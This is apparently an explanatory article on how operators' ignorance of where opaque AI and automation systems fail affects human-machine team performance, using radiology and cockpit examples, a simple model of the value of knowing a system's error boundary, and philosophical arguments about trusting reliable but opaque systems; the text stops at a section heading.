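# Human-machine teaming under opacity: how not knowing how a system works affects the use of AI tools

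## What opacity, trust and reliance mean

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. The machine may be an autopilot, an alarm, a diagnostic program or a language model. The person often does not know how the machine reaches its output. Engineering psychologists, doctors, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied the problems this causes, but they sometimes use different words for the same things.

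Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with the help of a diagnostic system that scores each scan for the likelihood of cancer. On one scan she sees nothing alarming, but the score is high. She has to decide whether to call the patient back for a biopsy, and she cannot look inside the system to see what raised the score.

The radiologist is the *operator*, the person who uses or supervises a system or acts on its output. *Opacity* means that she does not know, or cannot know, how the system arrives at that output. It depends on the person as well as the machine, since a program that is opaque to her may be less so to the engineer who built it. She will still have a *mental model*, a set of working beliefs about what the system does and when it fails. She may think, for example, that it is good with calcium deposits and poor with dense tissue. The *error boundary* is the actual line between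 the cases the system handles well and those it gets wrong, and her mental model may put that line in the wrong place.

*Trust* is her expectation that the system will do well. Calling the patient back because of the score is *reliance*. Following the system when it is wrong is *overreliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *underreliance*. *Automation bias*, in which the score replaces her own search of the image, can lead to overreliance. The hospital might try to prevent this with *cognitive forcing*, such as software that hides the score until she has entered her own reading. *Outcome feedback* is learning afterwards whether the system or the decision was right. It comes from the biopsy, but for the women she sends home it may come years later or never, so she will hear about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers.

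*Joint performance* is how well a person and a system do together, compared with each alone. *Augmentation* means the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means it does better than either one alone. If a radiologist reads 75 of 100 difficult scans correctly, the system reads 84, and together they read 80, that is augmentation without synergy, and the patients would have been better off with the system alone.

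### Where opacity comes from

Several things can keep the radiologist from understanding how the system works, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three. First, the manufacturer may conceal the workings from competitors or from people who would game them. A regulator with the power to demand disclosure could end that kind of opacity. Second, the workings may be open to inspection, but the radiologist lacks the training to follow them. A course or an expert colleague might help. Third, the system may be so large, and work so differently from a human reasoner, that nobody can follow it, including its own engineers. Even publishing the millions of numerical weights in a neural network would not tell her why this scan scored high.

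A fourth source, in practice, is that the system's behaviour changes after the operator has learned it. Our radiologist spends a year finding out that the system is weak on dense tissue. Then the manufacturer sends an update that fixes this weakness but introduces another, on images from an older scanner. Average accuracy goes up, but her mental model is now wrong about both kinds of image. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, treats keeping updates compatible with the expectations users have formed as a design problem in its own right.

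The problem predates machine learning. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737 pilots about trouble with the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use, and they did not all accept the same data format. Pilots sent in 54 reports of entries that the computer had rejected for this reason, often when they were short of time. In some cases, this contributed to altitude violations. An operator's knowledge can also become outdated when the software stays the same but the cases it handles change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert review written with military uses in mind, uses the term concept drift for situations that differ from those the system was trained on.

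### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the error boundary

Opacity concerns how a system arrives at its output, but much of what an operator needs to know is when that output will be wrong. An engineer can know every layer of the radiologist's system without knowing that it fails on scans with surgical clips. A radiologist may discover this by comparing a few hundred of its scores with biopsy results, without knowing anything about neural networks. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes the same distinction for pilots, who don't need to know the engineering in detail but must know how the system interacts with its environment.

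In a user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants played a computer strategy game with AI helpers that researchers had given specific failures. One helper stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood such a rule could better decide when to switch the helper on. They could also prevent the failure by using their own units to lure enemies out of that quadrant. Neither required knowing how the helper chose its moves. The paper conjectures that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better partner than a stronger one whose failures are hard to predict. However, it is much easier to learn a planted rule that fits in one sentence than to learn when most real systems will fail.

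Knowing how a system works still matters in situations the user has rarely or never experienced. Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a simulator and asked each how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottles on. Below 64 knots the autothrottles, which set engine power, will push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottles. Sixteen of the 20 left that step out. Aborted takeoffs are rare, so ordinary flying would not have shown these pilots the gap in their knowledge. Of the four who got it right, one could not say why the step was necessary and thought it was standard procedure, but would still have aborted the takeoff correctly. Other pilots could describe what the autothrottles do during takeoff but failed to apply that knowledge. Understanding the system was therefore neither necessary for a correct answer nor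 enough to ensure one. The study measured what pilots knew and did not test whether those who understood the system flew better than those who did not.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most work in the field takes its definitions from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated these meanings using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on other things, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the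 machine on. A radiologist may trust a system but skip it because it loads slowly, or doubt it but follow it because forty scans are waiting. An experiment that records only how often people follow a system therefore does not measure their trust.

In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. They argue that the less hope people have of understanding how a system reached a recommendation, the more their decision to use it depends on how much they trust it.

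Lee and See list three possible bases for trust in automation: performance (what the automation does, including its past reliability), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Opacity removes information about process. People then tend to infer from a good record that the method is sound, and philosophers disagree about whether a record can justify that inference. Lee and See also suggest that trust with a single basis is more volatile than trust with several. If so, trust based only on an opaque system's record should fall sharply after a failure. But the studies they cite for this concern trust between people, so the claim is still a hypothesis when applied to machines.

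In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and *disuse* for its neglect or underuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If one person in a thousand has a disease, a detector that catches nearly every case but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people will flag about fifty healthy people for each sick one, so a doctor who ignores its alarms will be right almost every time. Parasuraman and Riley used *abuse* for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which may cause both misuse and disuse.

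*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish it from resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust follows the system's particular functions and its moment-to-moment changes. The distinction matters because trust that matches the system's average capability can still be wrong in nearly every case.

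Suppose that 80 of the 100 difficult scans are ordinary and 20 come from patients who have had breast surgery. The system gets 76 of the ordinary scans right (95 percent) but only 8 of the surgical ones (40 percent), for a total of 84. Working alone, the radiologist gets 60 of the ordinary scans and 15 of the surgical ones right, for a total of 75. She believes that the system is right 84 percent of the time, which is correct on average but too low for the ordinary scans and far too high for the surgical ones. If she always follows the system, she gets 84 right. If she tries to match her reliance to its reliability by following it on a random 84 percent of scans and using her own reading on the rest, she can expect to get about 83 right, slightly fewer than if she always followed it. If she knows that the system does poorly on surgical scans and relies on her own reading for those, she gets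 76 plus 15, or 91.

The extra seven scans come from knowing the system's error boundary. For joint performance, calibration should therefore be defined strictly, as the match between trust or reliance and how reliable the system is on the case at hand.

### From control rooms to learned systems

Concern about opacity began in control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate, along with the job of monitoring the machine. But nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that operators cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them. A plant installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can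 only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways. Where an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

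Surveys soon showed that some airline pilots did not fully understand their cockpit automation. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55 percent of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent that it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods found much the same among 737 pilots, although only 135 of the 887 they approached replied, and pilots with problems to report may have been more likely to answer. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, reports nearly the same answers from 757 and 767 pilots surveyed at another airline a decade after Wiener. The autopilots in these studies followed rules that engineers had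 written and could look up. In a learned system, a training procedure fits the behaviour to examples and nobody writes the rules down. An operator who disagrees with such a system may therefore have no sequence of steps to trace, which is what Bainbridge wanted to preserve.

### Two claims to test separately

People who warn that opacity harms human-machine teams usually claim both that the team performs worse than the better partner would alone, or worse than the team could have, and that the operator's ignorance of the system is the cause. The National Academies committee made both claims when it judged that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI alone unless people can, among other things, understand and predict the AI. This is expert opinion, and the committee could be right that teams fall short but wrong about why.

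To test for a shortfall, researchers need to measure how well the person, the system and the pair each do on the same kind of cases. This comparison could show that the radiologist with the system does worse than the system alone, but not why, since she may have been tired or ignored the system's score. To test the cause, researchers have to hold the system fixed and vary what operators know about it, for instance by telling half of a group of radiologists about the surgical scans. Correlations are weaker evidence. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), earlier work found that more accurate perceptions of an AI tend to go with better team performance. Where researchers only observe this tendency, it may arise because able operators are good at both the task and judging the machine.

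In practice, one of the two claims can also be true when the other is false. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which calibrated trust was not enough for superior performance. It also cites an explanation for some of these results, which is that calibration makes no difference if the person and the machine are strong and weak on the same cases. Suppose the radiologist, like the system, gets only 8 of the 20 surgical scans right. If she knows that the system does badly on those scans and relies on herself for them, the total is 76 plus 8, or 84, the same as if she followed the system on every scan. The pair's lack of synergy is therefore not due to her not knowing where the system fails.

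## A model of what operators lose by not knowing where a system fails

The radiologist who knew that her system did poorly on surgical scans got 91 scans right instead of 84. The same reasoning gives a general formula for what such knowledge is worth. Sort the cases into types, and let h(x) be the person's accuracy on type x and a(x) the system's. An operator who doesn't know where the system fails has no reason to treat one type differently from another. Her best policy is to use whichever partner is more accurate on average, every time. This gives an accuracy of max(E[h], E[a]), where E is the average over all cases. If she knows both accuracies for each type, and can recognise the types, she can pick the better partner case by case and get E[max(h(x), a(x))]. The value of knowing where the system fails is the difference:

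E[max(h(x), a(x))] − max(E[h], E[a])

This loss is never negative, because an informed operator can always ignore what she knows. It is zero when one partner is at least as good as the other on every type. The formula does not include how the system works, so in this model opacity harms the operator only if it keeps her from learning a(x).

### A worked example

Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are type A and 20 are type B. The system is right on 95 percent of type A and 50 percent of type B, while the person is right on 80 percent of each.

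| What the operator does | Right on type A (of 80) | Right on type B (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on herself | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Always follows the system | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Follows the system on a random 70 percent of cases | 72.4 | 11.8 | 84.2 |
| Follows the system on A, herself on B | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Follows the system on B, herself on A | 64 | 10 | 74 |

The informed operator gets six more cases right than the system alone, all of type B. As with the radiologist, following the system on a random share of cases does worse than always following it. The operator who has the boundary backwards does worse than either partner alone. An operator could make this mistake if the cases that look hard to people are the ones the system handles well.

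Improving a system does not always reduce what operators lose by not knowing where it fails. If the system's accuracy on type A rises from 95 to 99 percent, the system alone gets 89.2 cases right and the informed pair gets 95.2, so knowing the boundary still adds six correct cases. If its accuracy on type B rises from 50 to 80 percent instead, the system alone gets 92 right, and the operator gains nothing from knowing the boundary.

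The model shows that not knowing where a system fails could by itself produce a shortfall, even in an operator who makes no other mistake. Because this follows from the model's definitions, it is not evidence that real operators fall short, or that ignorance is the reason if they do.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

In practice an operator has to estimate a(x) from outcomes, and it may change while she does so. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. The operator checks 20 cases in full and raises an alarm if she finds three or more errors. She would expect one error at the old accuracy and three at the new one. By the binomial distribution, she has about a 60 percent chance of catching the fall, and about a 7.5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If she waits for four errors, the chance of a false alarm drops to 1.6 percent, but her chance of catching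 the fall drops to 35 percent.

Hospitals face the same trade-off when they monitor surgeons with CUSUM charts, which add up the differences between actual and expected results and signal when the sum crosses a limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of limit in terms of average run length, the average number of cases before a signal. If our operator repeats her test on each new batch of 20, she will check about 34 cases on average before she notices the fall, and will have a false alarm about once every 265 cases.

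But an operator who checks every case in full has little reason to use the system. If she checks one case in ten, the system will have handled about 340 cases, and got about 50 of them wrong, by the time she has checked those 34. Her checks may also miss errors. If they miss half, her 20-case test detects the fall only 19 percent of the time, and if they miss all of them, the test never detects it.

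*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that outcomes in medicine are often delayed, costly or missing. It cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of delayed outcomes. A detector that received outcomes immediately signalled soon after the system began to deteriorate. With a delay of one month, it never signalled within the simulated period.

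Outcomes can even mislead people about a model's accuracy. If a model predicts that a patient will contract HIV, and the patient stays healthy because the doctor prescribed preventive drugs, the prediction looks like an error. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, this bias grows as a model improves patients' outcomes more, and it can prevent hospitals from detecting a real decline in the model's performance.

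Operators can observe incoming cases before the outcomes are known, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that they cannot estimate a system's new accuracy from these cases without assumptions about how the cases have changed. The same cases are compatible with different accuracies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more cases gives a more precise picture of them but cannot reveal how they now relate to outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a method that raises an alarm when plausible variants of a model disagree with it unusually often. Their proof that it detects deterioration also relies on certain assumptions about the change.

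Average accuracy can also hide where a system has got worse. A drop from 95 to 85 percent may mean a loss of ten points on every type of case or a collapse from 95 to 45 percent on a fifth of them. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can mask a decline in particular groups of patients. If an operator suspects the right fifth, checks five of those cases and raises the alarm at two or more errors, she catches the collapse 87 percent of the time, with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. Even a rough idea of where a system is likely to fail therefore greatly reduces the number of checks needed to notice a failure.

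It takes far more checking to establish that a system no longer needs to be checked. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule that 95 percent confidence in an error rate below q requires about 3/q audited cases in a row without an error. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 cases. An update that changes the system's behaviour restarts the count.

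### Why honest confidence scores are not enough

A system might spare the operator much of this work by attaching a calibrated probability to each answer. In the worked example, that would be enough. If the system gave 95 percent confidence on type A and 50 percent on type B, the operator could use the system's answer when its confidence was higher than their own, use their own answer otherwise, and get 92 cases right. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of this kind is safe in every setting.

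Peng and colleagues consider tasks where the true answer is 0 or 1. Two or more agents, such as a person and a system, each assign every case a probability that the answer is 1. Each agent is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p are 1s. Working alone, an agent answers 1 if its probability is above one half and 0 if it is below. A *collaboration strategy* is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a single answer. They call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always adopts the same agent's answer whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (When that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must return the same answer every time.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative,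 so any strategy that does not follow a single agent in this way will do worse than all of the agents in some setting.

To see why, suppose the two probabilities are averaged on 34 scans, 28 of which show cancer. The radiologist gives 14 scans a probability of 1, and all 14 are cancers. She gives 15 a probability of 0.8, of which 12 are cancers, and the other 5 a probability of 0.4, of which 2 are cancers. The system has the same record, but on different scans. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone classifies 29 scans correctly. Suppose also that on each of the six healthy scans, one partner gives 0.8 and the other 0.4, while on every cancer at least one is certain. The average for each healthy scan is then 0.6, so the rule classifies all six as cancer and gets 28 scans right, one fewer than either partner alone. Following the more confident partner fails on the same six scans.

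Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing a bad setting for every rule except the non-collaborative ones. If a rule does not always side with the radiologist, it overrules her at some pair of probabilities. They build a setting in which overruling her there is a mistake, so the rule does worse than she does and no better than the system. They build a second setting in which the rule does worse than the system and no better than the radiologist, then mix the two into one where it does worse than both. Calibration can't prevent this, because it fixes how often the radiologist is right when she gives a probability of 0.4, but not how often she is right when she gives 0.4 and the system gives 0.8.

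Someone who knew how the two partners' probabilities were related could get all 34 scans right by classifying a scan as healthy whenever neither partner was certain. That rule would fail in other settings, so she could only choose it if she had data on both partners and the outcomes. She can do without such data only when a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since following that partner is then always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one partner the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

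So even a perfectly calibrated confidence score from an opaque system can't guarantee a good result. The operator also needs to know how the system does on the cases where she would have answered differently. Synergy is still possible under the theorem, and need not be rare. A rule may do well in all the settings that actually occur, and how often real pairs achieve synergy is a question for experiments. The result doesn't depend on opacity, since the theorem applies equally to a system whose every step is public, if the rule uses only the probabilities. It doesn't apply to an operator who also looks at the type of case, as in the worked example, or who learns from outcomes when to follow which partner. It is also limited to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If answers are scored by the squared error of a probability, averaging is reliable in the sense defined above. Peng and colleagues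 leave open the question of tasks with more than two possible answers.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contains another impossibility result for yes-or-no questions. If the joint forecast always lies between the two partners' forecasts, it cannot be better than the better of the two on any case. For example, if the partners forecast 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, no number between them is better than 0.8. Outperforming the better partner on a single case is a stricter standard than synergy, because a joint forecast can be worse than the better partner's on every case and still be better than both partners' on average.

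### Measuring reliance and its costs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar comparison to analyse experiments. Their baseline is the score of the person or the system alone, whichever is higher. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the two recommendations in each case. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the operator adopts the system's recommendation. They split the operator's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal reasoner would lose if she had to adopt the system's recommendation as often as the operator does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, and comes from following the system in the wrong cases.

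Suppose that the task has yes-or-no answers and that the partners err independently within each type. They will then disagree on 28.4 cases in 100, of which 18.4 are of type A. The informed operator follows the system on those 18.4, or 65 percent of the disagreements, so the operator who follows it on a random 70 percent has nearly the right reliance level. An ideal reasoner held to 70 percent would still score 91.1. The operator who follows the system at random therefore loses 0.9 points by following it slightly too often and 6.9 points by following it in the wrong cases.

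Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much, but in the reanalysis, reliance loss was very small and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, even the ideal reasoner barely beat the AI alone, so participants had almost no chance of showing synergy. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of the useful information in a task ends up in people's decisions. In one task, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of it, but the decisions people made with those predictions contained only about 30 percent. These analyses show that people fell short of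 what they could have achieved, but they do not test whether ignorance of the system was the cause.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition for synergy that researchers can check by counting. They assume that when the person and the system agree, the final decision is their shared answer. The pair then achieves synergy if and only if the person is right in most of the disagreements where the final decision matches the person's answer, and the system is right in most of those where it matches the system's.

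Campagner and colleagues applied this analysis to seven data sets from clinicians who first made their own diagnosis and then saw one from a real or simulated AI. Three of the seven showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in 202 of those. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely on a strong AI so much that they stop correcting it. Their counts fit this explanation poorly, because clinicians in all four data sets kept their own answer in more than two thirds of disagreements. The analysis doesn't test what caused the shortfall.

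*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) comes closer to deriving a shortfall from ignorance of how good an AI is. In its model, a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity. If the person knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, she can benefit from any relevant information in them that she lacks. If she knows only the minimum strength of that relation, she needs a rule for using the estimates that is sure to help her whatever the actual strength. Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule exists if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only if the correlation is small enough compared with the minimum strength and the noise in her own estimates. So even an ideal reasoner may have to ignore useful advice because she doesn't know how good it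 is. This result limits guaranteed augmentation, meaning improvement over the person working alone.

Human and AI errors may often be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results. Several prompts that told the model to reason differently reduced the correlation, but only one made it negative, and only on the social science predictions.

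Opacity can also hide which evidence a system has used. Suppose a positive blood test raises the probability of a disease from 20 to 50 percent, and the system bases its recommendation on the same test. If the doctor treats the recommendation as new evidence of equal strength, she will arrive at 80 percent, although she has learned nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of double counting can make decisions worse even when the advice contains real information. This happens when the AI is weak and its evidence overlaps substantially with the person's. The model assumes this error rather than deriving it from opacity, but a doctor who cannot see what a recommendation is based on will find double counting hard to avoid. Knowing something about how the system works would help her, even if she already knew how accurate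 it was.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that operators can recognise the types. Suppose the operator in the worked example sorts each case into the correct type with probability r, then uses the partner that is better on the type she chose. She gets 74 + 18r cases right out of 100. If she sorts 90 percent of cases correctly, she gets about 90 right. If she sorts fewer than two thirds correctly, she would do better to follow the system every time. Knowing that the system fails on type B does not help her if she cannot tell type B from type A.

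Checking also takes time. Lijo models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend looking for errors in an AI's draft. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, but 600 to deal with later if missed, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. When the true rate is above about 8.5 percent, a worker who believes it is ten times lower appears to save 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A worker who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes. In this model, a worker who trusts a system too little loses much less time than one who trusts it too much by the same factor.

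Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs written by another AI. When the prompt understated the writer's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested for a causal effect by varying what the reviewer was told about the writer's error rate, but it did not test human reviewers.

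Workers may also check too little without being mistaken about anything. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the chance of success against her own effort. In its illustrative example, she succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Suppose the task takes her 2 units of effort and she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. With the paper's numbers, she gets 2.5 units of benefit from doing the task herself and 3.1 from handing it over unchecked, so she hands it over. Her employer's benefit falls from 6.9 units to 4.9. The employer would see a shortfall, but telling the worker more about the system would not remove it. The paper also shows that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can make a worker switch from doing everything herself to delegating everything.

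Finally, the person's own accuracy may change. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) formalises Bainbridge's old worry that as a system becomes more reliable, people need their own skill less often and get fewer chances to practise it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance lowers the long-run distribution of skill, but this follows largely from its assumptions that assistance replaces effort and that skill depends on effort. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and who lose skill as they delegate. The AI can therefore improve performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than if people had never used it.

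Suppose the operator in the worked example always follows the system, and her accuracy on type B falls from 80 to 50 percent for lack of practice. The formula then gives a value of zero for learning where the system fails, although she and the system could have gained six cases before her accuracy fell.

Researchers have to follow people over time to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose measuring a "skilling effect" by taking the algorithm away from people who have been using it and comparing them with people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

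## Whether a good track record can replace understanding

In the model just described, an operator who knows how accurate a system is on each type of case gains nothing by learning how it works. People also use many things well without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. Shepherds rely on their dogs, and managers on their colleagues, without being able to see how they think. If a good track record is enough in these cases, it may be enough for AI systems too.

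A plausible mechanism has sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that some authors consider it a potentially "lethal prejudice" to favour interpretable medical AI even when it is less accurate. One of the paper's arguments for interpretable systems is that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. That is a good reason to expect clinicians to use them, but it doesn't show that the preference is good for patients.

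### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the most careful argument for relying on opaque systems. They write about computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a person could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a simulation's result, they could never be justified in believing any.

Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even if nobody can follow its steps. They start from process reliabilism, a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't make another good one likely.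 The drinker can expect another good cup from the reliable machine without knowing how it works.

Scientists still need some way to tell that the simulation is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require them to show this, but Durán and Formanek do, and they describe four sources of evidence. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, see whether differently built models agree, look at which methods have worked or failed before, and ask experts. As an example of agreement between models, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regional populations, agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10 percent on how much of the population it would affect. Each source needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends.

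The argument therefore requires more than a run of successes. Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*, using the example of a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained on about 1,850 ID photos. The network was about 95 percent accurate at distinguishing people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still thinks Wu and Zhang had no justification for calling anyone a criminal based on their face, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about either. On this view, somebody must understand the problem but need not understand how the network works.

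The person who tests a system is rarely its operator. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) agrees that opacity makes no difference to testing a model's reliability, but points out that the people affected by its decisions usually lack the expertise to test it. A radiologist is often in the same position. She relies on a record that the manufacturer or a regulator compiled, so she has to trust them as well as the machine.

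### What a record can miss

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) questions whether people need opaque systems. She calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate, at least when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

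Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that the score omits it. They would not learn this from statistics on the program's accuracy. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score already covers the seriousness of the crime will ignore relevant evidence. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know that a recommendation is based on a blood test may count the test twice.

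Rudin compares models rather than the judges who use them, so she doesn't test whether opacity makes judges' decisions worse. Her evidence is also weaker for images, where deep networks have a large advantage, and she wrote before today's language models existed.

A less accurate system can be worth choosing if it shows operators where it fails. In the worked example, an operator who didn't know the error boundary got 86 cases right by always following the opaque system, which was 95 percent accurate on type A. If an interpretable system let her see that she should handle type B herself, she would still get 86 right with a system that was only 87.5 percent accurate on type A. But if she had already learned the boundary from a good record of the opaque system, she would get 92 right with that system, and the interpretable one would have to match its accuracy on type A to do as well.

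Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that a system's track record matters but thinks scientists should still try to understand the system, partly because they often have no independent way to check its results. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If it discards one that would have revealed new physics, the mistake will never appear in its record because nobody will find out about it.

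Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data. These kinds of knowledge reveal different faults. In telescopes carried by balloons, for instance, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data even if the algorithm and code are correct. Google researchers made a network generate images of what it recognized as a dumbbell, and the images included arms. They suspected that its training photos had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. A good track record on similar photos would not have revealed that the network might fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor.

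People can find some faults without looking inside a system. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors because the results differed. Durán and Formanek recommend this kind of comparison.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that two models can both predict a phenomenon perfectly even if only one shares the phenomenon's structure. No measure of reliability will distinguish them. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn how the phenomenon works, but an operator who only needs correct outputs has no reason to care unless the models would give different answers in cases the track record doesn't cover.

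### Handlers and dogs

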